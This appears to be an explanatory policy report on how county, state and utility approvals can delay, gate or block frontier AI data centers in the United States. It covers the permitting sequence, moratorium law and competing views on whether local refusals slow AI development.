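# Can State and Local Refusals Delay or Block Frontier AI Data Centers?

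## The approvals a frontier AI facility needs and who can refuse them

A data center houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest ones under construction in the United States hold chips for artificial intelligence, and their developers need permission from many separate bodies before they can start operating. A county board decides on the use of the land, a state agency on the exhaust from the generators, and a utility on the electricity supply. Thirty-eight states offer the industry tax incentives, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. But more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions by August 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's briefing for developers. Whether such refusals can hold back the most advanced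 AI systems, or only change where companies run them, depends first on who can refuse what and how a developer can respond.

### Size and function

A frontier AI facility is a data center large enough to train the most capable AI models or to run them for many users. The usual measure of size is electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which draws on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

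Epoch expects about 80 percent of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They cover only the computing hardware. On Epoch's default assumptions, cooling and electrical losses add roughly 20 to 40 percent at peak, so a developer's figure for a whole campus will look larger than Epoch's.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that trend continues, a campus that would have matched the record on schedule will have half the record capacity if it opens seven months late.

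Training a model and running it for users (inference) put different demands on a site. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run as thousands of chips working near full power for days or months. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train one version of its Llama 3 model. Hour by hour, the load resembles that of a large, steady factory, but when the chips stop to exchange results it can fall to 20 or 25 percent of its peak within seconds and then jump back. Inference load rises and falls with the day and the week, and the operator can't delay requests until power is cheaper because users are waiting for answers. Training has no users waiting, so in principle its developer can choose from more counties. The same campus can do both kinds of work, though, and Epoch warns against treating a whole site as one training run.

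### One project through its approvals

In October 2025 CyrusOne, a Dallas-based data center company, applied to build on about 280 acres of farmland in Sangamon County, Illinois. *CyrusOne Wins Approval for Sangamon, Illinois Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) gives the site's full power demand as up to 634 MW, which on Epoch's ratios would leave some 450 to 530 MW for computing, enough for a frontier facility. The project may not be meant for frontier AI, however. *Data Center Proposal Could Reshape Sangamon Economy* (Eccles, 2026) reports that Ryan McCrady, who runs the local economic development body, said it would primarily serve cloud storage, and the advertised cost of $500 million looks far too low to include AI chips on that scale. The case is still useful because the sequence of permits would be much the same whatever the servers did.

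A developer first needs land, which it acquires through a private transaction. The law firm Reed Smith advises developers to check zoning, easements and utilities before buying, which may include paying the power and water providers to study what serving the site would require.

The fight was over zoning. The land was in an agricultural zone, so CyrusOne needed a conditional use permit, which lets an owner put property to a special use on terms the local government sets. The government can later revoke the permit if the owner breaks those terms, according to AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers*. On February 19, 2026, the county's Zoning Board of Appeals backed the request 5–0, in a vote that Illinois Times described as nonbinding. The elected County Board made the binding decision. On March 23, it heard nearly four hours of speakers, many of whom asked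 it to wait for possible state rules, and tabled the request 15–13, according to NPR Illinois' *The Sangamon County Board tables vote on a massive data center* (2026). Two weeks later, the board approved the request 17–10, with one abstention, as NPR Illinois' *Sangamon County Board approves a controversial data center project* (2026) reported. The zoning stage took about six months, and a refusal could have ended the project.

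The permit alone did not authorise construction. The county's zoning administrator told WAND that the company still had to submit a plan for review, and Broadband Breakfast's *Sangamon County, Illinois, Approves $500M Data Center After Heated Debate* (2026) noted that other permits were still needed. In June, Olsen's *Area data center updates* (2026) reported that work should begin that summer. Residents sued in July over the county's procedure, and a judge dismissed the case with prejudice on November 6, according to WLDS's *Sangamon County data center lawsuit dismissed*.

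CyrusOne promised closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water, and money to dredge a nearby lake. *Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026) compared three Illinois projects and found no public cap on water withdrawals and no metering arrangement for this one. McCrady said the company would buy electricity under a separate agreement that would not change the local cooperative's rates. The company asked for no local tax breaks. Illinois has offered state incentives since 2019, but Governor JB Pritzker has since directed a pause on new agreements, according to the law firm Vorys.

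Approval within six months is quick. In Maryland, Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) allows 12 to 24 months for rezoning, 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan, 6 to 9 for a site plan, 6 to 9 for engineering plans and a few more for grading and building permits. Done one after another, these steps would take 39 to 65 months, not counting an optional sketch plan. But local, utility and environmental reviews often run at the same time, according to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a handout for lawmakers. The grid connection can take longer than any of these reviews. MMCG Invest, an investor's page and so a weak source, says OpenAI's Abilene site would have faced a wait of "up to five years" for a new utility connection.

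The table follows the order of the approvals. Its times come from single places, and no national average stands behind them.

| Approval | Who decides | How long it takes | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | The private owner | No set time | Costs the developer that parcel; another may serve |
| Rezoning or special-use permit | County board or city council, usually after a hearing before a planning or zoning board | About 6 months in Sangamon County; 12–24 months for rezoning in Maryland (Rodgers Consulting) | Ends the project at that site unless the developer wins in court, redesigns or reapplies |
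| Site plan, grading and building permits | Local planning, building and fire officials | In Maryland, 6–9, 2–3 and 1–2 months | Developer can usually correct the plans, since officials apply existing standards |
| Water and sewer | Local utility; a state agency for new water rights or direct discharge | Varies; Utah sets a 20-day protest period for water rights | Developer can cut its water use or seek another supply, which may bring in state reviewers |
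| Air permit | State agency, applying federal and state law | At least 30 days of public comment in Utah; site monitoring can add about a year (Utah Legislature) | Developer can appeal, or propose fewer or cleaner generators |
| Utility contract and interconnection (the approval and equipment that join a large user to the grid) | Utility and grid operator; in some cases the state utility commission | Possibly years | Developer can accept a later or phased connection, or generate power on site |
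| Tax incentives | State agency or legislature; local government for property tax | No set time | Raises the cost but forbids nothing |
| Federal permits, only where the project touches federal land, protected waters or species, or needs another federal action | Army Corps of Engineers, Fish and Wildlife Service, land agencies | Depends on the permit | Developer can sue, or redraw the site to avoid the federal question |

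Federal agencies have a limited role in approving AI data centers. Ungovr's *United States*, a legal summary from a little-known publisher, finds no federal statute that licenses a data center as such. The law firm Holland & Hart ties historic-preservation review to projects with a "federal nexus". A campus on private farmland without wetlands may need no separate federal approval if the state issues its air permit.

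The most important distinction within the zoning row is whether a project fits the existing rules or needs them changed. In Utah, as in many places, a project that fits the rules goes through administrative review, in which officials check it against a standard. A project that needs the rules changed requires a political decision, and elected officials can refuse a project simply because they don't want it only when making that kind of decision. According to AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits*, many jurisdictions permit data centers "by-right" in certain zones, which means that a project that meets the zoning criteria gets approval automatically and the local government has no chance to attach conditions.

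In October 2025, the Board of Supervisors in Campbell County, Virginia, refused a developer's request to lift an old site plan that bound a piece of industrial land. The developer then returned with three concepts that county reviewers found consistent with the plan, according to the county's *Cabin Field Road Site Facts*. Data centers are allowed by right in that zone, so the concepts needed no special permit and the board had no vote on whether a data center could go there. The county had yet to give formal site plan approval.

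Developers can also avoid much of the interconnection approval by generating their own power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest proposals of early 2026 still plan to generate all their power off the grid. The utility then has much less to refuse, and according to the Utah handout, some private-generation arrangements involve the state's utility commission little or not at all. But gas turbines that run all day emit far more than backup generators that run only in an outage, so this choice makes the air permit harder to get. It may still be worthwhile if the air regulator decides faster than the utility regulator.

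### Veto points, and what a refusal achieves

Political scientists call a step like the Sangamon County vote a veto point. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, used the term for places in a political system where opponents can stop a law. She compared the lobbying of medical associations in Switzerland, France and Sweden to explain why doctors had blocked public health insurance reforms in some European countries and failed to in others. She argued that the difference came from whether the political system gave opponents a veto point, rather than from the power of the medical profession, which was the usual explanation.

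In construction, a veto point is a step at which one body's refusal is enough to stop or delay a project. Immergut's argument carries over fairly well. Angry residents packed meetings in both Sangamon County, Illinois, and Hood County, Texas, but the Illinois board could have refused, while the Texas commissioners mostly believed they could not. The strength of opposition is a poor guide to what gets built unless one also knows whether any officials the opponents can vote out have the power to refuse. A tax incentive is a veto point only for a project that would not go ahead without it.

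A refusal can have several outcomes, and public argument about data centers tends to run them together.

To *block* a project is to end it at a site. The word says nothing about what the developer does next.

The right measure of *delay* is how much later a project's first chips run. The length of a pause can be misleading. Suppose a county imposes a one-year moratorium (a temporary halt on accepting or granting applications) on a campus that must wait three years for its grid connection. If the zoning work can still be finished before the connection is ready, the moratorium causes no delay. A three-month pause could cause a longer delay if it made the developer lose its place in an equipment order.

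Officials *gate* a project when they allow it only once it meets stated conditions. City of St. Louis officials did this when they granted a project a conditional use permit with requirements on noise, power and water. Sultana and Ahmed describe how DeKalb, Illinois, caps a Meta data center at 200,000 gallons of water a day and reads the meter itself. A developer who can meet the conditions can build, though meeting them costs money and sometimes delays the project.

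The *relocated share* is the fraction of refused computing capacity that companies build elsewhere within a given period. If counties refuse 1,000 MW and companies build 800 MW of it in other counties, states or countries within three years, the relocated share over three years is 80 percent and 200 MW remains unbuilt. For refused capacity *C* and relocated share *r*, the unbuilt capacity is *C*(1 − *r*). The relocated share depends on the period chosen, since a project that seems canceled after one year may be built in another state after four. The share is also hard to measure because companies don't usually announce that a new campus replaces a refused one.

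### Why some counties may pause construction and others may not

American local governments get their powers from their states, and some states give more than others. Under Dillon's Rule, a nineteenth-century legal doctrine, a town or county has only the powers the state has granted it, and courts read those grants narrowly. Places with home rule can act on local matters unless state law forbids it. Most states mix the two, often giving cities more freedom than counties.

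A local government's power to pause construction depends on state law. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* describes a statute that explicitly grants this power as the safest basis for a moratorium. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota have such statutes, and Eagan, Minnesota, adopted a one-year moratorium in February 2026. Elsewhere, local governments rely on the police power, their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. Legal authorities in New York and Louisiana have accepted that basis for reasonable restrictions. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected it in 2001, holding that the power to adopt a zoning ordinance does not include the power to suspend one. Pennsylvania has since made local consent a precondition for state data center permits, according to McGuireWoods, so a township there may be unable to pause all projects but able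 to refuse each one individually.

State lawmakers can also take this power away from local governments, which is called preemption. West Virginia bars its counties and municipalities from limiting qualifying data center projects "in any way". In Utah, a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority exercises land-use authority in place of the county in areas it has taken on.

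Texas is the important case because developers plan to build so much there. The state grants limited home rule to cities above 5,000 people and restricts counties further, according to the policy firm MultiState. Counties, unlike cities, mostly cannot zone land. Hood County, with 62,000 residents, faces proposals for eight data centers on more than 7,600 acres, according to KSAT's *Eight data centers threaten to transform this small Texas county* (2026). Its commissioners voted down a data center moratorium in February 2026, for the second time, and asked the state attorney general whether they had the authority to adopt one, according to KERA's *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium* (2026).

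In a 2023 opinion, the provisional attorney general, Angela Colmenero, told one county that Texas law gave counties no specific authority to ban solar farms, and that their powers over roads and public health probably did not allow a ban either. The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023) reported the opinion and quoted a lawyer for residents who pointed out that such opinions have no legal force. Hill County adopted a data center moratorium but dropped it in June 2026 after a company sued for $100 million, according to Texas Public Radio's *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (2026).

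Nearly half of the data centers planned in Texas would be in unincorporated areas, where city regulations don't apply, according to a Texas Tribune analysis carried by KSAT. Cheap land must explain some of this, but experts told the Tribune that easier approval was also a reason. Counting the places that can refuse a data center therefore overstates the effect of that power, because developers tend to choose places without it.

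Where a county may pause approvals, state law often limits the pause to a year, although Harvey County, Kansas, voted in January 2026 for one that runs through 2028. Ypsilanti, Michigan, adopted a 60-day pause. Pauses also raise a concern under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when government takes property. The Columbia post recommends that local governments protect themselves by exempting applications already on file. Similarly, when Loudoun County, Virginia, tightened its rules, it exempted many applications submitted before February 12, 2025, according to McGuireWoods. Such exemptions are sensible legal caution, but they spare the projects closest to construction, which would have been the first to add computing capacity.

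### What the reviewers examine

The Utah handout tries to list every reviewing body, covering land use, building and fire codes, air emissions, water rights, drinking water, wastewater, electric service and wildlife. None of the bodies listed is responsible for asking what model a company will train in the building, how capable that model might be, or what tests it has passed. The statutes behind these reviews mostly date from well before such questions arose, and they deal with effects on neighbours and natural resources.

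Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, reviewed 473 data center bills from the 2026 legislatures and found that state lawmakers were also concerned with data centers as physical installations, whatever their use. He notes that worry about AI itself motivates some of the activists at county meetings but is almost entirely absent from the state bills. The main exception he describes is a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would pause AI data centers until Congress adopts comprehensive AI safety laws and labor protections. Congress has not passed it.

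If an official refuses a permit over water use, the developer can submit a new application that uses less water, which the official must then consider. At Project Cardinal, a 14-building campus planned for Yorkville, Illinois, the developers first projected using 500,000 gallons a day. By July 2026, they had switched to air-cooled, closed-loop equipment and lowered the projection to 42,500 gallons, and the city had set contractual penalties for using more than 71,400 gallons in a day. The change greatly reduces the projected demand on the aquifer but does not limit what the servers may compute.

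## Three views of local and state refusals

The outcome in Yorkville was a success for residents worried about the aquifer, who got most of what they could have asked for, but it did nothing for people who hoped the dispute would slow AI down.

People who argue about refusals take roughly three positions. Some think refusals slow the AI companies and want towns and states to use them more. Others think companies will build the facilities somewhere anyway, so a place that refuses only gives up jobs and tax revenue. They want government to speed up approvals or override the refusals. A third group thinks AI needs more control but that stopping construction is a poor way to get it. These positions don't follow party lines, and people who share one often hold it for different reasons.

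### Refusals as a brake

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, thinks Congress has fallen far behind AI and that a few billionaires are making the decisions in the meantime. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced their bill to pause AI data centers. The bill is meant to slow AI so that democracy can catch up, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In a speech reported by Mother Jones (2026), Sanders said the time gained would be used to work out how to make AI safe and how to share its benefits with working families. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports that he went further in early December, when he called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor and asked for a pause on advanced AI and a ban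 on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities.

A law about AI models would do this more directly, but supporters of refusals focus on buildings because that is where people without lobbyists have a say. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, the writer and organizer Astra Taylor calls data centers "local chokepoints". An AI company can design a model without any town's permission, but it needs permission to build the data center that runs it. Taylor says she likes the idea of democratic governance of AI, but argues that ordinary citizens can't get it without leverage, since they have neither a direct line to the president nor millions of dollars to spend. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), from the left-wing magazine Jacobin, likewise presents a moratorium as "the only leverage we have" rather than as the goal.

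Those who argue that communities have real power point to cases in which one body's refusal was enough. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, part of a toolkit for stopping data center expansion, cites Groton, Connecticut, which paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, then banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, a limit that rules out any frontier facility. The institute recommends pauses of at least 180 days to give residents time to learn about proposals and respond.

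Local authorities can refuse utility service as well as zoning approval. In April 2026, the utility authority that serves Ypsilanti, Michigan, imposed a one-year halt on providing or approving water and sewer service for data centers, according to Fortune (2026). The halt covers a facility that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory are developing, which needs the authority's water despite having a state university and a federal laboratory behind it.

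A refusal that only delays a project may still win concessions. A company racing its rivals loses by waiting, so it has a reason to offer them in exchange for earlier approval. WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, provides some evidence of this. It describes technology companies promising to take fewer tax breaks, keep fewer secrets and give more money to the places that accept them. Officials from Google and Meta told the AP that they were trying to be more open with communities. None of these promises concerns what the companies may train, so they are evidence of leverage over the terms of construction but not yet over AI.

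New York Governor Kathy Hochul makes the mildest version of the argument from concessions. In July 2026, she paused state environmental permits for large data centers for up to a year. WXXI News' *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026) reports that she expects developers to value clear rules and come back "on our terms". She wants better projects and has not said she wants to slow AI.

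Supporters of refusals know that developers can move projects elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that met resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, and then moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it still shares the same air as Memphis. The institute calls this a collective action problem, in which each town's decision affects its neighbours and no town can solve the problem alone. It therefore recommends pauses at every level, starting with local ones, and a national pause to close the gaps between them.

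Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, has organized along these lines. In January, it launched a campaign that helps residents fight local proposals and presses Congress for a national halt (Food & Water Watch, 2026). More than 520 organizations had signed its letter to Congress by June, according to the group's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A new coalition lends national groups' members and resources to state and local campaigns.

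The November 2026 midterms gave this strategy some support. By one count, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, which Sanders called an unmistakable message to Congress. Ballotpedia, an election reference site, counted 53 of 54 by November 20, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

The Data Center Working Group's *The Data Center Debate Coming to Your Statehouse*, the notice for a December briefing that AI Now co-hosts, says nine governors or governors-elect have promised or begun pauses. It also says advocates concluded that a state moratorium had become the most viable option after milder proposals for more transparency, protection for electricity customers and cleaner power repeatedly failed in the Virginia and Georgia legislatures.

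These allies have different priorities. The Food & Water Watch letter is mostly about energy, pollution, water and electricity prices, though it also mentions lost jobs and economic concentration. MediaJustice, which backs the coalition, stresses that developers target low-income communities and communities of color. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for a moratorium after his party's losses in November, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). He has focused on electricity bills, and in February he cosponsored legislation that would require data centers to have their own power source.

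Some people who mainly fear losing control of AI also argue for joining the movement, though they wouldn't defend a moratorium as good policy in itself. They point out that the movement's members chose to fight where they had the most power. In return for their help, they would ask for something of their own, such as a clause in a county's ban that forbids companies to release untested models there. Courts might strike down the clause, but it would make voters and officials think about what an untested model is.

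The coalition's breadth helps it win votes, but it also lets companies satisfy some members without satisfying others. A campus with its own power plant would meet Hawley's main demand but would not address Sanders's fear of superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an essay from Food & Water Watch's partner organization, tries to unite the two concerns by asking Democrats to support both a moratorium and a ban on superintelligence.

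### Refusals as a loss to the places that refuse

President Trump responded to Hochul's pause by writing that the taxes and jobs from data centers were "LIQUID GOLD" and would now go to other states, mostly Republican ones. In late August, he wrote that people who speak out against the projects must want to end up "backwards and poor" (Herrington, 2026, *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up ‘Backwards’*). His argument is that a refusal changes who hosts a facility and collects the taxes on it.

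*The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) makes this case most fully. People want cloud computing, medical research, financial services and AI whether or not a particular county allows a data center. If the county refuses, the developer goes elsewhere, and the county loses the investment and any influence over the design. Its residents still use the services and pay their share of regional grid costs. The electricity shortage that prompted the refusal also remains, because a moratorium does not add generators or transformers.

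The best figures for what a state could lose by refusing data centers come from Virginia, which has more data center capacity than any other state. Getlen (2026), in *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, cites an estimate by the state legislature's auditor that the industry adds $9.1 billion a year to Virginia's GDP, along with 74,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in labor income. The auditor also warned that unconstrained demand for power in Virginia would double within ten years, mainly because of data centers, and that building enough infrastructure for even half of that demand would be very difficult.

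The industry's own figures are much larger. In a 2026 study commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that data centers supported 5.5 million American jobs and $927 billion of GDP in 2024. Depp cites the study cautiously. The jobs total includes jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on workers' spending, and only about 1 million are direct jobs. The study measures activity connected with the industry and can't show what one campus would bring to one county.

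Builders have a more immediate interest. EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* cites an industry association's report that 42 percent of its members with annual revenue above $100 million have data center contracts. Another association warns that moratoriums could damage the wider economy if they succeed broadly, because construction now depends so heavily on this work. Sanders seems to accept part of this argument. *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026), in the conservative site Townhall, reports that he acknowledged the risk and blamed the technology companies for it.

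Depp also objects to moratoriums as a way of making decisions. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among many people, who share it through prices. The right place for a data center depends on thousands of facts about substations, fiber routes, water, land and customers, and no governor can know them all. Developers can learn from a high electricity price or a long wait for a connection that they should use less power, build their own supply or give up, but a moratorium gives them no such information.

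Depp's example is Texas, where regulators reported requests for 474 gigawatts from about 1,800 proposed projects, more than five times the state's record peak demand. When the state asked 377 companies for details of their plans, 28 replied. A freeze holds up the serious projects along with the speculative ones. He would separate them by requiring proof that a developer controls its site, construction deadlines, and deposits that the developer forfeits if it makes no progress.

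Depp wants data centers to pay the costs they cause, and he has some evidence that utilities are moving in that direction. By early 2026, utilities had created at least 38 special tariffs for very large customers, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026, with terms such as minimum bills and exit fees. The consultancy E3 found no quantitative evidence that other customers had systematically subsidized data centers in the past. The Data Center Coalition paid for that report too, and E3 warned that the research was too limited to predict the future. E3 also attributed about half of a recent rise in capacity prices at PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to growth in peak demand, most of it from data centers. Depp accepts this and blames the other half on plant retirements, supply constraints and badly designed market rules.

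He also argues, to people who distrust the technology companies, that a moratorium meant to restrain Big Tech could entrench it, because a moratorium protects existing data centers from new competitors and the largest firms are best able to wait, sue or move.

Trump's other main argument is about China, which he says "could not be happier" about the backlash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says communities that reject data centers*. In November, he said the United States was ahead in AI but could fall behind if opposition slowed construction.

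This is in tension with the argument about relocation. If New York refuses a campus and it is built in Texas instead, New York loses the taxes but the United States loses no computing capacity. Refusals weaken the country only if they become so common that companies build less, later or abroad. Trump appears to have building abroad in mind, since he also threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that put data centers in other countries, though he had not yet discussed the idea with his staff. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that AI advocates feared New York's pause would embolden Democrats elsewhere to add restrictions. Food & Water Watch also expects refusals to spread.

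Supporters of more construction disagree about what government should do. Depp would let local governments enforce general rules on noise, traffic and wastewater, but would abolish special tax breaks for data centers. An AT&T executive wants federal permitting rules that override conflicting state ones, while a Commerce Department adviser prefers guidance that states may adopt or ignore (Saxena, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*, 2026). The Trump administration has also promoted building on federal land, partly to get around state and local opposition, according to American Journal News, a pro-Democratic outlet (*Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*, 2026).

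Trump's advice to communities in November was gentler than his posts. He told them to "make the deal" and negotiate for tax breaks, lower utility bills, money for teachers or direct payments. This advice only works if communities can refuse, because a developer has little reason to pay for permission it doesn't need. Overriding local refusals would therefore weaken the bargaining position that Trump tells towns to use. But money may not settle the matter. Saxena reports that $1.3 billion in tax revenue has not won over residents of Loudoun County, Virginia.

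### Construction as the wrong thing to control

Some critics of Sanders's bill share his fear that humans could lose control of AI, but they object that a halt to construction affects only one of the things that make AI more capable. Existing data centers would keep running, and companies would put their money into getting more from the chips they have, or into power supplies for when the halt ends. On this reasoning, a year-long halt might delay the most capable models by only a few months, and expecting it to last even a year is optimistic, because investors and AI companies would lobby for repeal from the start.

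They also ask how anyone would use the months gained. The bill would not make other countries stop, and these critics would rather see powerful AI come from companies that employ safety researchers in a country with a free press than from China. They want enforceable safety rules at home and a treaty against building superintelligence. Inspectors would verify compliance with the treaty by monitoring the computing done in data centers.

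These critics also worry that voters and legislators may come to see AI safety as part of a left-wing environmental campaign, which would make it harder to win support for later proposals to control AI. Much of the public opposition to data centers concerns water and electricity, and the critics think many of the environmental claims are wrong.

The evidence since then is mixed. Hawley's support counts against the worry, as does a September Quinnipiac poll, cited by Common Dreams, in which 55 percent of Republicans opposed new data centers in their communities. But although the opposition is bipartisan, Democrats gained from it. In a CNBC poll, 65 percent of voters who considered AI and data centers an important issue said they had voted for a Democrat for Congress, according to Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*.

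Other critics are concerned mainly with harm to communities. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research institution, argues that pauses may quiet residents for a while but won't slow the national momentum behind projects under way. It also argues that estimates of data centers' effects on electricity, water and air vary widely because companies don't share their data. A county that learns nothing during a year-long pause will face the same argument when the pause ends. Brookings would accept a moratorium if officials used it to gather data, question developers and negotiate community benefit agreements, which are contracts that commit a developer to provide specific benefits in return for a community's support. It also wants binding protection for electricity customers in place of the companies' voluntary pledges.

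A third group cares most about who holds power. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes local opposition as legitimate but poorly suited to its target. According to the essay, the companies can withstand losing many proposals, and they would rather argue about the speed of construction than about how schools, hospitals and law firms use their products.

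Schneier and Sanders think opponents succeed mostly against early, speculative projects that might never have gone ahead. When officials in Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a facility backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued the township of 3,000 people and got a settlement that let them build. Schneier and Sanders also doubt that demand for huge data centers will last, since smaller models already run on people's own computers and phones. They want states to regulate how companies use AI and to tax AI computing, and governments to develop public AI systems that don't have to make a profit.

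Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, the article Taylor was replying to, makes a related argument from the left. Its author, Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability, calls a moratorium "a massive strategic blunder for the Left". People support one because they want to stop wealth from concentrating, but she thinks it would probably concentrate wealth further. She also warns that industries tend to move their environmental damage to places with weaker government and cheaper labor. A moratorium that pushed data centers out of well-organized American communities could repeat this pattern. She would instead regulate AI as a public utility. Depp would reject that remedy, but he too expects a moratorium to strengthen the companies its supporters distrust.

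These critics disagree about AI itself. Schneier and Sanders think talk of catastrophe serves the companies by making their products look so powerful that controlling them seems like the world's most important problem. Supporters of a treaty against superintelligence think it really is the most important problem. A tax on computing might satisfy the first group, but the second would judge it by whether it stopped anyone from building a more dangerous model.

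Taylor's reply to Buck applies to all of them, because each proposes a better rule without saying what would make the companies or Congress accept it. Brookings, for instance, pointed in July to the Ratepayer Protection Act, proposed federal legislation meant to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills. According to American Journal News, critics called it largely symbolic because it would require state regulators to hold hearings on how to share costs, but not to adopt anything. Common Dreams reported that Senator Chuck Schumer called it a fraud and rallied Democrats to kill it. A town that wants protection now has no way to make Congress write a stronger bill, but it can refuse a permit this month.

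But a county board's leverage is limited to what it controls. It can trade its approval for a limit on water use, but not for a federal testing law or a treaty, which it has no power to enact. Supporters of refusals therefore need local pressure to build until Congress acts, and critics doubt that this pressure will reach Congress as a demand about AI.

### The questions on which they part

Some of this disagreement is about values, so counting projects won't settle it. A person who would give up economic growth for a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe will judge the same evidence differently from one who wouldn't. Much of the rest depends on five questions of fact and law.

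1. How much do refusals stop? Supporters point to defeated projects and successful ballot measures, while Schneier and Sanders say that many of those projects were unlikely to go ahead. The Texas queue shows why this matters. If developers ask for five times the power the state has ever used at once, most of their projects will never exist whatever any county decides. A useful count would separate projects with money, a site and a customer from the rest.

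2. Do refusals survive in law? A brake that fails whenever a developer sues will mostly stop developers who can't afford to sue. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*, a law firm's advice to clients, reports that several jurisdictions have rescinded or replaced their moratoriums after legal challenges. A replacement need not be a defeat, because many governments adopt a pause in order to write permanent rules. What matters then is whether the new rules still allow officials to say no.

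3. What can Washington do? Sanders wants the federal government to extend the local refusals to the whole country, and some in the industry want it to override them. AI Now wants any federal moratorium law to leave stricter state and local rules in force, since a national law could otherwise take away the powers that the movement started with. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but Trump remains president and could stall a federal crackdown.

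4. Where do refused projects go? AI Now and Depp agree that developers often respond to a refusal by building elsewhere. She-said-he-said accounts of single projects won't establish how often, and the relocated share matters to every position. If nearly all refused capacity goes to other states, Depp is right about local losses, but the fear of falling behind China loses much of its force. If much of it is never built, the brake works and the national cost is real. If it goes abroad, American communities lose the income and American regulators lose some of their control, which is the outcome that both Trump and Buck want to avoid.

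5. Does delay lower the risk from AI? For a refusal to do this, it must leave less computing capacity in the world for a time, the shortage must hold back the most dangerous models, and somebody must use the time to make them safer. Sanders expects Congress to use it. His critics expect companies to spend it improving their methods on existing chips. The answer also depends on which risk one means. Air pollution near a site falls if nobody builds there, even if the developer moves to the next state. The danger of losing control of AI does not fall with it, because a model trained in the next state is just as capable.

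## How many projects local opposition has stopped or delayed

Data Center Watch, a research project that follows campaigns against data centers in the United States, is the usual source for claims about how much these campaigns have stopped. Its staff read local news, government filings, petitions and social media, and keep a database of projects that run into trouble. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years to March 2025 and found that $18 billion worth of projects had been blocked and $46 billion worth delayed.

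The table compares that report with the later ones. The 2025 values come from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* and *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, and the full-year number of projects comes from Fortune (2026). The 2026 values come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and, for the second quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Average per project |
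|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | At least 12 | $64 billion | $5.3 billion at most |
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

The periods overlap, so adding the rows would count some projects twice. The dollar totals are also rough. The 2025 summary gives $156 billion in one place and $152 billion in another, and it includes only projects whose value is public.

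Data Center Watch described early 2026 as a structural shift rather than a spike. In the following quarter, the number of disrupted projects fell by 40 percent, to 45, and their value fell by nearly half. That number is still more than twice the figure for the same quarter of 2025, so opposition has clearly spread. But the average project in the count has become much smaller, and frontier AI facilities are very large, so a rising number of disrupted projects could mean little for frontier AI.

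### What the totals count

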